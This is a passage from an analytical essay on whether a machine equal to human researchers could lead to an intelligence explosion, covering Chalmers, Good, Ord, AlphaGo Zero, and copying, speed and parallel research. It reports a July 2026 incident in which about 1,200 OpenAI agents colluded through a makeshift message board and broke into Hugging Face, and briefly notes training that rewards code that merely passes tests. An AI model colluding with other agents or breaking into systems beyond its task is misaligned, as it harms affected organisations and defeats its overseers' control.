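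Engineers may not need to model the brain. Chalmers makes this point against another critic, Arkady Plotnitsky, who had raised a similar worry about complexity. Artificial evolution only has to reach an intelligent system by some route, not repeat the history of life. Present-day language models were also built without an adequate model of the human brain, by training them on text and practice problems. Landgrebe and Smith could still reply that such systems will always fall short in open-ended situations, but this reply becomes less convincing with each new kind of task the systems learn. Their objection also applies only to computers, so it doesn't rule out a better biological brain.

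### Are people universal explainers?

The physicist David Deutsch accepts that people could build a machine with a mind. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he argues that it could not be superhuman in any deep sense, because people are already "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that anyone can explain. Similarly, an old desktop computer can run any program that a supercomputer can, given enough time and memory. On this view a machine might think faster than a person or hold more in memory, but it could not have an idea that humans could never understand. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, an online collection of such objections, quotes his remark that "I see no reason to single out AI as a mould-breaking technology", since billions of humans already exist.

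Hutter doesn't discuss Deutsch, but his comparison of species seems to favour the opposite view. He says that a dog is not a slow human, and a worm is not a slow dog. Intelligence has increased in ways that speed doesn't explain, and he sees no good argument that humans are near the top. Deutsch can reply that the step to universality came somewhere between apes and people, and that no further step of that kind remains. Hutter's comparison can't settle this, because no known animal is more intelligent than humans. People have explained things far outside their ancestors' experience, such as the insides of stars, but this doesn't show that they can understand everything.

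If Deutsch is right, a person could follow any explanation that a machine produced, given enough time, notes and patience. But some explanations might take a person ten thousand years to follow, and most people would reasonably call a machine that found one in an afternoon more intelligent than they were. The old desktop computer can in principle run a modern weather model, but no forecaster would use it, because the forecast would come too late. People already judge each other this way. If one student could learn calculus in a month and another needed twenty years, nobody would say that they were equally good at mathematics.

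*Criticisms of intelligence explosion* replies that speed and easy copying could transform the world by themselves. Deutsch's view, then, is mainly about what people could eventually understand. He may be right about that even if machines come to do nearly every intellectual task far better than anyone alive.

### Ceilings

Intelligence may have a limit even if humans have not reached it. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), the AI researcher Toby Walsh gives a fundamental limit on intelligence as one of his reasons for doubting that an intelligence explosion is inevitable.

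Intelligence has a maximum under Legg and Hutter's definition, which they call universal intelligence. Scores always lie between 0 and 1, and Hutter describes an ideal agent, called AIXI, that achieves the highest score possible. No real machine can be AIXI, because choosing its actions would take infinite computation, but better machines can get closer to it. Hutter says that, at face value, this upper limit rules out an intelligence explosion.

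Hutter uses games to explain how intelligence could have an upper limit. If the world contained only tic-tac-toe, the most intelligent possible player would be one that never lost. Many people can play that well, and a computer a billion times faster could play no better. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to examine every line of play to the end of the game, but nobody can carry it out, so chess players can keep improving without ever reaching the limit. Hutter thinks the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, though probably not a perfect Go player.

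Changing the scale can make the same progress look quite different. Suppose perfect chess scores 1 for intelligence, and a program improves from 0.9 to 0.99 and then to 0.999. On this scale it has almost stopped improving. But if I is that score and we measure 1/(1 − I) instead, the program goes from 10 to 100 and then to 1,000, and its score grows without limit as it approaches perfect play. Hutter thinks the original scale gives the truer picture in this case. He also points out that a very small advantage can decide who wins a race, so a small gain near the maximum might matter a great deal to competitors.

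The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, separates six kinds of ceiling:

- **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and would not always succeed.
- **Resources.** The solar system has one star out of some 200 billion in the galaxy, and expansion beyond it would be slow.
- **Hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may do far less computing than physics allows.
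- **Algorithms.** The best possible neural network may be far less intelligent than some other program running on the same hardware.
- **Training data.** Records of many subjects leave out a great deal, especially skills that people can't put into words.
- **The starting system.** The first AI in a series may have faults that stop the series early.

Only the limits of intelligence itself and of resources apply to every possible mind. A limit on silicon chips or neural networks might stop one company's machines from improving, but a better mind of another design would still be possible.

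Two of Ord's examples show what a perfect reasoner could not do. One is prediction in chaotic systems, where small errors grow quickly. Suppose that the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. Measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend useful forecasts by about twenty days, because the error would take about ten doublings to return to its original size. Measurements a million times more accurate would extend them by about forty days. A superintelligence might build better instruments and make better use of their data, but it could not work out next year's weather without the necessary information.

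Ord's other example is an unbalanced game. A strong chess player can give a beginner an extra queen and still win. But a player with only a king left, however intelligent, will nearly always lose to an opponent who has a king and a queen and knows the standard method. Greater intelligence lets a player overcome a larger disadvantage, but some disadvantages are too great for any player.

A limit on intelligence would weaken the argument that equalling human intelligence leads to exceeding it only if the limit were close to the human level. If the most intelligent possible system were a thousand times better than people at science, by some reasonable measure, machines could pass people by a wide margin before they stopped improving. Ord warns that people who write about intelligence explosions sometimes assume the process ends in a perfectly rational machine, when it might level off well below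 that.

People already do some tasks as well as possible. They can play perfect tic-tac-toe, and nothing can guess the results of a fair lottery better than they can. Intelligence makes a difference only at tasks between the trivial and the impossible, and people could do much better at many of those. Fermat's last theorem went unproved for more than 350 years, although a proof was possible all along. A mind that could have found it in a week would have been better at mathematics than everyone who tried. Engineers also keep finding cheaper ways to train models and better layouts for chips, so present designs are not the best possible.

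Physical limits also seem far off. Hutter cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^15 and 10^16 operations a second. The largest supercomputers already perform more than 10^18. The estimates for the brain are uncertain, and more operations don't guarantee more intelligence, but hardware evidently isn't limited to speeds just above the brain's.

Limits on data are more likely to fall near the human level, because today's models learn so much from records of human work. Practice can take a machine past its examples when there is a clear way to score the results, as in a game or a mathematical proof. Ord notes that much recent progress has depended on such scoring, and that performance may level off without it. A machine trained this way might become superhuman at mathematics while its judgement about politics or friendship stayed close to that of the people it learned from.

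Hutter considers whether people are already close to the limit of intelligence. Behaviour that seemed irrational has often made sense once someone identified the right goal, so people may be better at achieving their goals than they look. "I doubt this, but cannot rule it out either," he writes. His doubt seems reasonable, since no one has found a physical or mathematical limit near the human level on tasks such as research and design.

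Chalmers mentions another possible limit. Humans might be able to create minds only up to their own level, even if far better minds are possible. He finds this unlikely. If it were true, machines that equalled people might also be unable to create better minds.

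## The argument from equal machines to superior machines

The usual argument that machines could go on to create better minds is Good's. He put it in a few lines in 1965, which can be spelled out as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any person could.
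4. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so it could design a machine better than itself.
5. The same reasoning applies to that better machine, and to each one after it.
6. So machine intelligence would grow explosively and leave human intelligence far behind.

Good didn't state step 4. Chalmers supplied it when he restated the argument in 2010.

Step 5 is open to doubt. Good's first ultraintelligent machine is better than people at design because, by definition, it is better than people at everything. But the next machine is only "better" in some way, so it might be a better physicist than the first machine without being a better designer.

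### What changes if the machine is only equal

Suppose the machine merely equals the people who designed it. Step 3 then implies only that it could design machines as good as those people can design. The only such machine known to exist is the machine itself, so the argument shows only that it could design another equal, which could in turn design another. Good needs a further step to get from equality to superiority.

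The equal machine could contribute its labour. Suppose a laboratory of 1,000 people who design AI systems builds one machine that works exactly as well as the average designer. The laboratory now has the equivalent of 1,001 designers, or 0.1% more labour. If the next design would have taken 1,000 days, and the time depends only on labour, it will now take about 999. One such machine would therefore make little difference, but the work would go much faster if the laboratory could run many copies.

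The example also shows why comparing one machine with one person can mislead. No single designer could have built the machine, so even if it equals one designer, it doesn't equal whatever built it. Hanson made a related point in his reply to Chalmers, where, according to Awret, he held that people who want to track an intelligence explosion should look at what groups achieve together and not at individual minds.

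Good tried more than once to supply the missing step. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he gave an early version of the argument, writing that an explosion would begin once somebody designed a machine "good enough" to design a better one. That is true almost by definition, but it leaves open whether a machine equal to a person would be good enough.

Three years later, Good (1962) was more specific. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* began with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Good thought engineers could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby at many times the expense, and that a further small percentage increase in cost would get them to "the baby Newton and better". They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He guessed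 that all this would happen in 1978.

Good gave no figures for the step from baby to baby Newton, but the idea behind it is reasonable. Newton's brain was made of the same materials as everyone else's and can't have needed much more food, so whatever made him exceptional probably took few extra resources. Such a difference can still be hard to find. Biologists have had billions of ordinary brains to study and still can't say what to change in one to produce a Newton. The comparison also goes only as far as Newton's level of intelligence, and Good's words "and better" extend the argument beyond the most intelligent humans without further support.

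Good considered that machine intelligence might have a limit, because a brain with too many neurons, real or artificial, might be impossible to organise, in the way that businesses and countries can grow too large. He thought it "odds on" that no such limit existed. If one did, he suggested, specially bred human geniuses might find a way past it.

### Chalmers's three premises

There is another way to get from an equal machine to a superior one, and it doesn't depend on the equal machine doing any work. The people who built it might simply carry on and build a better one. Engineers who have built a bridge 500 metres long may well be able to build one of 600 metres, though the first bridge does nothing to help. Chalmers relies mainly on this idea. His argument has three premises:

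- Equivalence: before long there will be AI, a machine at least as intelligent as an average human.
- Extension: if there is AI, then soon afterwards there will be AI+, a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- Amplification: if there is AI+, then soon afterwards there will be AI++, a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

Each premise comes with the qualification "absent defeaters", and "before long" means within centuries.

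Chalmers gives two arguments that machines can equal human intelligence. The first is that the brain is a machine, people will one day be able to simulate its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and such a simulation would be AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Carl Shulman and Bostrom pointed out a weakness in the second argument. Evolution may almost never produce intelligence, but any beings able to ask how often it does would still live where it had succeeded. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role. The step from equal to superior machines doesn't depend on either argument, because it assumes that an equal machine exists.

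The case for extension depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, a way of making intelligent systems that people can easily improve to make more intelligent ones. He argues that:

1. If there is AI, an extendible method will have produced it.
2. People will soon be able to extend that method.
3. Extending it will produce AI+.

Chalmers thinks the last two steps follow from the definition, so only the first is open to question. This seems too quick, because his "AI" need only match an average person, while his "AI+" has to beat everyone who has ever lived. A method that people could improve only enough to take a machine from the level of an average person to that of a good engineer would fit the definition of "extendible" but fall far short of AI+. The problem mostly disappears if the equal machine already matches the best humans, because any clear improvement would then be enough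 to reach AI+.

Chalmers argues for amplification by mathematical induction, which shows that a claim holds for the first case in a series and that each case leads to the next. If the best human designers score 100 on some scale of intelligence, they might build a machine that scores 110. Chalmers assumes that a designer 10 points more intelligent than another can build a machine 10 points more intelligent than the other's best. He calls this the proportionality thesis, and Aleksander and others dispute it. If the thesis holds, the 110 can build a 120, the 120 can build a 130, and the ninetieth machine scores 1,000. It would be enough for the thesis to hold for a hundred steps or so, provided that they added up to superintelligence.

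The series cannot start from a machine that only equals its designers. If people scoring 100 could build nothing better than a machine scoring 100, the gap between designer and machine would be zero, and every later machine would also score 100. So the induction applies only after somebody has built the first superior machine, and the claim that equality leads to superiority depends entirely on the extension premise.

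### Defeaters and obstacles

Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money. Others are motivational. People may decide they don't want better machines, governments may ban them, or the machines may be unwilling to create successors.

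When Chalmers discussed a ban with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they mostly thought the United States would not attempt one, because a ban would make a foreign power more likely to build such machines first. Good had already considered a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by adding new equipment. Chalmers thinks that if anything prevents an intelligence explosion, it will most likely be a motivational defeater.

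He distinguishes defeaters, which would prevent the result even though all the premises were true, from structural obstacles, which would make a premise false because the ability was missing. One structural obstacle would be a limit on intelligence near the human level, and another would be a limit on the minds that humans can create. A third is that each gain in intelligence might lead to a smaller one, so that a 10% improvement led to one of 5% and then to one of 2.5%.

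Chalmers admits that a lack of resources could count as either a defeater or a lack of ability. Suppose a laboratory knows how to build a superior machine but would need more electricity than its whole country generates. Chalmers could say that the laboratory has the ability but a defeater is blocking it, while a sceptic could say that without enough electricity it lacks the ability. On Chalmers's reading, the argument could be sound even if no superior machine ever appears. Predicting whether one will appear therefore requires estimating how likely the defeaters are, which the argument doesn't do.

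### Methods that produce equals

Some ways of making a human-level mind give no obvious way to make a better one. Having children is an example, and Chalmers notes that better sex would not produce more intelligent babies. People have always had children, but this has taught them almost nothing about how to produce superior minds, because reproduction works without parents understanding it. Genetic engineering might make children more intelligent, but then genetic engineering would be the extendible method, meaning the one that can be improved to produce greater intelligence.

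Brain emulation, the close simulation of a particular brain, has a similar limit. Early emulations might be crude, and better scanning would make them more accurate, but a perfectly accurate emulation of an average engineer would still be an average engineer.

Chalmers accepts this but argues, probably rightly, that emulation would still help people find an extendible method. Researchers could copy an emulated brain, change one thing in the copy, give both the same problems, and undo the change if the copy did worse. They can't do that with a living person. But this research might last for decades, and its outcome would be uncertain.

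He thinks three other methods are more likely to be extendible beyond the human level: writing an intelligent program directly, evolving one by artificial selection, and machine learning. Almost every program has had room for improvement, and if a learning process led to AI, engineers could probably improve the process or run it for longer. Machine learning matters most today, since it produced all the leading models. Whether it can be extended beyond the human level depends partly on what the machine learns from.

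### Whether imitation stops at the human level

Language models are first trained to predict text that people wrote, and they are rewarded for matching what the person wrote next, including the mistakes. A model that perfectly predicted beginners' chess moves would play like a beginner, and it would score worse if it chose a stronger move. Imitation resembles emulation in that improving it brings it closer to the original.

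The limit is not exact, though. Suppose that three doctors each diagnose 80% of cases correctly and make their mistakes independently. A model that learned to give the majority's answer would be right about 90% of the time, more often than any of the doctors. But if most doctors make the same mistake, the model would learn it too. Some text also records the world more than human thinking. An astronomer can copy a measurement from an instrument without being able to predict it, but a model that reliably predicted the next measurement in the table would understand something that the astronomer didn't. It is hard to say whether training on text can take a model that far, and in which subjects.

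The original AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that plays the board game Go, shows the difference between imitating people and learning from results. DeepMind first trained a network on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, and it learned to predict the human's next move correctly 57% of the time. DeepMind then had this network play against versions of itself and adjusted it to favour moves that led to wins. The adjusted network won more than 80% of its games against the one trained only to imitate. The full program also searched ahead through possible moves, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

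AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, used no human games. It started with the rules and played at random. Before each move, it used its network to suggest promising lines of play and searched ahead through them, usually finding a better move than the network's first guess. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the move the search had chosen and the winner of the game. The better network improved the search, which gave the network better moves to learn from. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none.

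For comparison, DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. This network predicted human professionals' moves better than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero surpassed it in playing strength within a day.

Human examples did not limit the original AlphaGo to human-level play, because DeepMind added practice and search. The later program, AlphaGo Zero, didn't need human examples. In a sense it still learned by imitation, but it imitated a slightly better version of itself, which it could always produce by searching. That worked because the rules of Go determine who has won, so a computer could score millions of games without human judgment.

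Engineers now train language models in a similar way on problems whose answers a computer can check. They might give a model a mathematics problem with a known numerical answer and let it try sixteen times. A program marks each attempt, and training makes the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. A computer can also check software by running a set of tests, and a proof written in a formal language by confirming that each line follows from the ones before. Because nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem, the method doesn't limit it to the level of human solvers.

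This kind of training doesn't work if the problems are too far beyond the model, because if it fails all sixteen times, it has no success to learn from. The check can also be wrong. A program might pass every test but fail on a case nobody thought to include, and training on those tests would then encourage programs that merely pass them.

A lot of intellectual work can't be checked automatically. A computer can't mark a legal strategy, a history of the French Revolution or a decision to spend five years on one theory instead of another. A drug trial gives a definite answer, but only one, and it might take years. Companies can instead train a model on people's ratings of its answers. The model can still become better than its raters at the work, because people can often recognise work they couldn't have produced. A reader may know which of two novels is better without being able to write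 either. But once the raters can't tell a better answer from a worse one that sounds better, their ratings stop being a useful guide.

Machine learning therefore looks extendible beyond the human level in subjects where results are easy to check, but the case for its extendibility is much weaker elsewhere. It may be extendible in some subjects and not in others, whereas Chalmers treated each method as either extendible or not.

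### The critics and Chalmers's replies

The philosopher Jesse Prinz objects in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom* (Prinz, 2013) that if Chalmers's reasoning were right, the singularity would already have happened. He draws on Bostrom's simulation argument, which holds that superintelligent beings could run so many simulated worlds that most people who ever existed would live in one, so we probably do too. Prinz adds that our creators would probably destroy us before we built anything that could threaten them.

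Chalmers replies that such beings would probably run millions of simulations at once and look only at the statistics, as scientists often do with simulations now, so an unwatched world would pose little danger to them. He also points out that destruction by our creators would be a defeater, which his conclusion already allows for. That answer seems sufficient, because even if Prinz were right, he would have shown only that something will stop people from building superior machines, not that an equal machine couldn't lead to one.

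McDermott's objections address extension more directly. Awret reports that McDermott argued that programming, hardware and artificial evolution are not extendible. Better hardware, for example, depends on breakthroughs that nobody can schedule. This is a good reason to doubt that AI+ would come soon after AI, but a weaker reason to doubt that it would come at all.

McDermott (2012) also tried to prove that there are no extendible methods in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP. P = NP is the claim that whenever a computer can check a solution quickly, it can also find one quickly. Most computer scientists think it is false. But McDermott's version of an extendible method has to produce programs that efficiently solve every problem, up to a growing size, in a class for which nobody knows a fast general method, and a superior machine needn't do that. One such problem is to find the shortest route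 through a long list of cities. No person can reliably solve it for thousands of cities, and a machine that usually found shorter routes than people do would be superior at the task even if it never found the shortest.

McDermott added that no method can be extended without limit, and that a series of ever-smaller gains may never pass a certain point. Chalmers answers that extension needs only a small, finite improvement, and that his case for amplification doesn't rely on extendible methods, because he expects more intelligent systems to invent new ones. On shrinking gains, he had defined each machine in the series as better than the last by at least a fixed amount, so a critic has to explain why some machine couldn't build the next one. Chalmers is right about the logic, but his definition doesn't show that gains of that size would occur.

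Aleksander thought that people would need complete knowledge of their own minds before they could design anything more intelligent. Chalmers replied that emulation, evolution and machine learning could all succeed without it. The development of language models since then supports Chalmers's view.

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen emphasised that human intelligence is inseparable from its surroundings. Chalmers says that engineers could give a machine a robot body and a society of other machines, and the argument would continue. This answers the claim that machines can't equal people, but it makes the step from equal to superior machines harder. If much of a person's intelligence comes from thousands of years of accumulated culture, a better brain might achieve little more until it had a better culture to learn from, and it isn't obvious that anyone could produce one quickly.

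Another possibility is that human intelligence is a "bag of tricks". One commentator suggested this in a discussion of Chalmers's argument, according to *The Singularity, Again*, a post on a philosophy blog. If so, engineers may have no single thing to increase. They might have to improve hundreds of separate abilities one at a time, and some might not improve at all.

My favourite objection would be hard to choose from a symposium, but the one Chalmers himself singles out came from outside it.

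A teacher at one of his talks in Berkeley pointed out that Good's reasoning applies equally well to teaching. A superteacher would be someone whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is one kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow.

Teachers have trained other teachers for centuries without an explosion in teaching ability, so something must be wrong with the parody. Chalmers suggests that we may not know how to train a superteacher, that a teacher who is 10% better needn't produce pupils who are 10% better, and that the capacity of the human brain limits what any teacher can do. The last point is a real difference, because a designer of machines can change the hardware. The other two could apply to machines as well. The parody shows that Good's conclusion depends on how much each round of improvement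 helps the next, and not only on whether an activity can be applied to itself.

### Equality at everything or at AI research

Chalmers compares machines with people overall, but his argument depends on only one ability, the ability to design intelligent systems. He notes that a machine far below the human level in general could start the process if it could design something significantly better than itself, though he isn't sure such a machine is possible. He also restates the argument in terms of particular abilities, such as programming, so that it doesn't need a single measure of intelligence.

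The argument therefore needs a machine that equals AI researchers at the tasks that make up their work. A machine that equalled the average adult at everything would have many abilities that this work does not use, and might still lack the expertise that it requires.

Some of those tasks are easy to check, such as finding a training method that needs less computing. Others are hard to check, like the decision to spend five years on one theory. Judging that the whole field is working on the wrong kind of model is one of these. Training on checkable results could make a machine much better than its designers at improving familiar kinds of model, but no better at thinking of new kinds.

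Such a machine could still help produce superior machines, without ever having an original idea about where the field should go, if familiar models have a lot of room for improvement. If those models are close to their limit, the laboratory would need original ideas, and a machine that merely equalled its designers at finding them might have to search for as long as they have. In either case, one machine equal to one researcher would speed up the work very little, so much depends on how many of them the laboratory could run and how fast.

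## What copying and speed would add to an equal machine

Copying a trained model takes little longer than copying any other very large file, and the copy has every skill the original had. A laboratory with one machine equal to a researcher could therefore soon have as many as its computers could run, and it might run each one faster than a person thinks. This could give the laboratory abilities well beyond any person's, even if nobody improved the machine's design.

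In his book, Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing person or organisation across many fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly more intelligent in a way that speed and numbers don't explain. Faster hardware might turn an equal machine into a speed superintelligence, and copying might make it a collective one. Neither would directly produce a quality superintelligence, though Bostrom thought any of the three could eventually develop the technology to create the others.

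### Running faster

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, calculates that a mind only 10% faster than an equally skilled rival gains more than a month of extra thinking time every year. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Bostrom argues that a machine might think up to a million times faster than a person. At that speed it would do a year's thinking in about half a minute, but waiting a day for the result of an experiment would be like a person waiting 2,700 years. Speed would therefore help most in mathematics and programming, which consist mainly of thinking, and least in work such as drug trials.

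In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) raises the usual objection that speed alone doesn't bring intelligence. Adapting an idea from Vinge, he points out that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess.

Speeding up a dog's mind wouldn't enable it to play chess, but a machine equal to a researcher can already do research, so running it faster would produce more research in the same time. The dog example does count against the hope of reaching human intelligence just by speeding up something less intelligent. For the same reason, a speed superintelligence might not be a quality superintelligence. A club chess player given a week for every move would play better than usual, but might still lose to a grandmaster who took two minutes, because the club player wouldn't know which lines were worth studying.

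*AGI Safety Literature Review* offers two replies to Walsh. The first is that a machine might use better mental representations than people do, and so think better as well as faster. That may be right, but it assumes a better design. The second is that engineers might emulate a human brain, and a fast emulation of a person would not be much like a fast dog.

Walsh also argues that human intelligence depends on many years of experience and training, which a faster clock may not replace. A fast machine could read and practise quickly, but it would still have to wait for a patient to recover or an election to take place. Walsh was arguing against runaway growth, and he still expected machines to exceed human intelligence within thirty or forty years. Yampolskiy (2017) had raised similar objections in *The Singularity May Be Near* a year before Walsh, but leaned towards expecting a singularity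 anyway.

### Copying, rest and editing

A copied machine needs no upbringing, and its owner pays only for the hardware it runs on. A child needs two or three decades before it can do most skilled work, and Sotala cites an estimate that raising one in the United States costs more than $200,000 over 18 years. Bowden thought that a machine only as clever as a person would be pointless because people can have children, but its owner would gain by adding copies as long as each one earned more than its hardware cost.

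A machine also doesn't need to sleep. A person who works 40 hours a week is at work for less than a quarter of the time, so one machine that never stopped would put in about as many hours as four people. For emulated people, who might get tired, Sotala describes a suggestion by Carl Shulman. Their owner could save a copy of each person when rested, delete the tired version later and start again from the saved one. (The saved copy would not remember the work done since, so somebody would have to keep good notes.)

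Copying would also let an engineer edit and test thousands of versions of a machine at once, as researchers might with emulated brains. Sotala thinks such editing might remove boredom or common errors of reasoning. But editing improves the machine's design, so its benefits go beyond what copying and speed alone would add to an equal machine. Editing also depends on how easy the machine is to understand, and nobody can find which of the billions of numbers in a language model are responsible for overconfidence. A mind that edited its own motives might even end up wrongly believing it had achieved its goals.

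Large groups of people often cooperate badly because each member can leave the work to the others. Copies with the same goal would have no reason to do this, so Sotala thinks they could cooperate perfectly. But their goal might not be their owner's. Chan and colleagues report that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work separately on security tests, but coordinated through a makeshift message board and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Cooperation made the agents more capable, but not in a way OpenAI wanted.

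### Sharing what one copy learns

Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer and one of Chan's co-authors, has emphasised a further advantage. What a person knows depends on the strengths of the connections in their brain, and no two brains have the same connections. A teacher therefore can't copy the relevant connections into a pupil, but has to explain the subject in words while the pupil's brain adjusts its own connections. This is slow, and much of the teacher's knowledge never reaches the pupil.

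Two copies of a digital model have the same parameters in the same order. Suppose one copy trains on chemistry and the other on law, and the chemistry training would raise a certain parameter by 0.02 while the legal training would lower it by 0.01. A computer can average the two changes, raise the parameter by 0.005 in both copies, and do the same for every other parameter. After many rounds, both copies have learned chemistry and law, though each has trained on only one of them. AI companies already train large models this way, with thousands of chips processing different examples and combining the results. Hinton concludes that a group of identical models can learn from far more experience than any person could have in a lifetime.

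Averaging the copies' parameters works well only while the copies stay nearly identical. If they train separately for a long time, the same parameter may serve a different function in each, and averaging may damage both. A running model's parameters are normally fixed, so agents at work can share what they learn only as people do, through notes, code and records of failed experiments.

Sotala describes a more selective kind of copying, in which one mind learns a skill and passes it to the others as a self-contained module. This requires skills to be separable, which they may not be in a neural network.

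### Counting the copies

Chan and colleagues estimate how many researchers' work a single company's hardware could do. They count in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model produces. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of about 5 × 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which they treat as one researcher's working day. So the calculation is:

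10^13 tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10^5 tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10^7 researchers

That is 20 million. The number of tokens in a researcher-day could be ten times higher or lower, so the range is 2 million to 200 million. By comparison, leading AI companies currently employ thousands of researchers.

The result is a total amount of work, which the company might get from 20 million copies running at human speed or, if its chips allowed, 2 million running at ten times that speed.

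The method comes from *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* by Epoch AI, a research organisation, which estimated about 7 million, with a range from 400,000 to around 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that AI systems could already do. Epoch AI also divided OpenAI's computing power by an estimate of the brain's and got about 100,000.

The estimate by Chan and colleagues assumes that all the computing power OpenAI uses to run models would go to research. If nine-tenths of it still served customers, the 20 million would fall to 2 million. The estimate also assumes that a model that runs for a day does a day's worth of good research. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that when agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a human had to intervene at least once in more than half of the cases.

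The most important assumption, which Chan and colleagues state explicitly, is that a machine as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models, but this is doubtful. At the price Epoch AI gives for GPT-5, $10 per million tokens, 500,000 tokens cost $5. In August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of tokens a day at the prices outside customers pay, and a tenth of them used more than $7,000, so the average per researcher must have been above $900 a day. OpenAI also reports 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, which puts the cost of each agent-day at about $300 or more.

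That is 60 times $5, and would reduce 20 million researchers to about 330,000. The comparison is rough, partly because the $300 includes OpenAI's profit margin and the cost of text the agents read as well as text they write. But it suggests agents doing real research may already cost much more than the estimate assumes.

If an expert-level machine needed 1,000 times as much computing power as the estimate assumes, a researcher-day would take the computing power that now produces 5 × 10^8 tokens. The company could then run the equivalent of 20,000 researchers, with a range from 2,000 to 200,000. Epoch AI puts the total staff of the leading AI companies at around 10,000, and not all of them are researchers. Adding the equivalent of 20,000 researchers would still be a large increase, but 2,000 would be fewer than the existing staff. Each researcher-day would cost about $5,000 at GPT-5's price,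 which is more than most human researchers earn in a day.

The cost might not stay this high. Chan and colleagues cite a finding that the price of a given level of language model performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. At those rates, a thousandfold difference would disappear in one to just over three years. But the savings would come from better software and hardware, not from copying the same machine.

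### Whether more researchers mean faster research

Doubling a bakery's ovens, bakers and flour can double its bread, but doubling everything in a laboratory might just produce each discovery twice, and the second time is worth almost nothing. The economist Phil Trammell builds on this difference between goods and ideas in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He argues that the usual models of research wrongly assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds progress by the same proportion, however many there already are.

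He gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double its productivity in the next ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, usually several times over. AI research has similar delays. A laboratory can't skip them by testing every possible model at once, because even if each parameter could take only two values, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions.

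A formula called Amdahl's law, which Sotala also uses, shows how much such delays matter. If a fraction f of the work can be divided among n workers and the rest must happen in sequence, the work goes faster by a factor of:

1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/n)

Suppose a project would take one researcher 100 weeks, and 90 of those weeks of work can be divided among copies. A million copies would finish the divided part in almost no time, but the other ten weeks would remain, so the project would go only ten times faster. Running the copies faster would shorten those ten weeks if they were spent thinking, but not if they were spent waiting for a model to train.

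Trammell says machines should be much easier to coordinate than people. A new copy can start with everything the others know about a project, and it can read every experiment log. He expects this to cause a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can usefully work together, but not to remove the limit on that number. Better tools would raise the limit further, and developing them is itself research. He thinks automating research will probably still produce a technological explosion. How fast it happened, or whether progress settled at a higher steady rate instead, would depend on how quickly the limit rose and on whether improvements became harder to make with each new generation of machines.

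Nobody knows how many agents can now work on a problem before extra ones only repeat each other's work. Trammell suggests testing this by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently. Without such experiments, we can infer little from an estimate of 20 million researchers about how much faster research would go.

### The same mistakes and the missing genius

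Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so a majority vote among them would correct few errors, unlike a vote among doctors who err independently. Trammell argues that a hundred copies of Einstein might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

He expects this problem to shrink, because engineers can change an artificial network much more easily than a brain. They could train some copies on different material, or reward them for pursuing unpopular theories, and might end up with a more varied team than any group of people. But the more the copies differ, the harder it becomes to combine what they learn by averaging their parameters, so a laboratory that wanted more variety would lose some of Hinton's advantage.

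Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius. Whether they could depends on the problem. Suppose that each attempt by an average researcher has one chance in 10,000 of success, that the attempts are independent, and that anyone can recognise a correct answer. Then 50,000 attempts would have a more than 99% chance of producing at least one success. But if the answer needs an idea that average researchers never have, even a billion attempts would fail. And if correct answers are hard to recognise, a good idea could get lost among thousands of bad ones.

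How much copying would add depends heavily on which humans the machine equals. A laboratory that copied a machine equal to the best living researcher would have millions of exceptional researchers, all with the same strengths. If the machine equalled only an average researcher, the laboratory would get through ordinary work much faster but might still wait years for an important new idea.

### Societies of agents and people

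Companies and universities already do things that no individual can. Sotala cites James Bach's argument that human-level machines would make such organisations more powerful but not fundamentally different. Sotala replies that an organisation can add people but can't make them think faster, and that organisations often become less efficient as they grow. An organisation of machine copies could add workers and speed them up, and its members might cooperate better.

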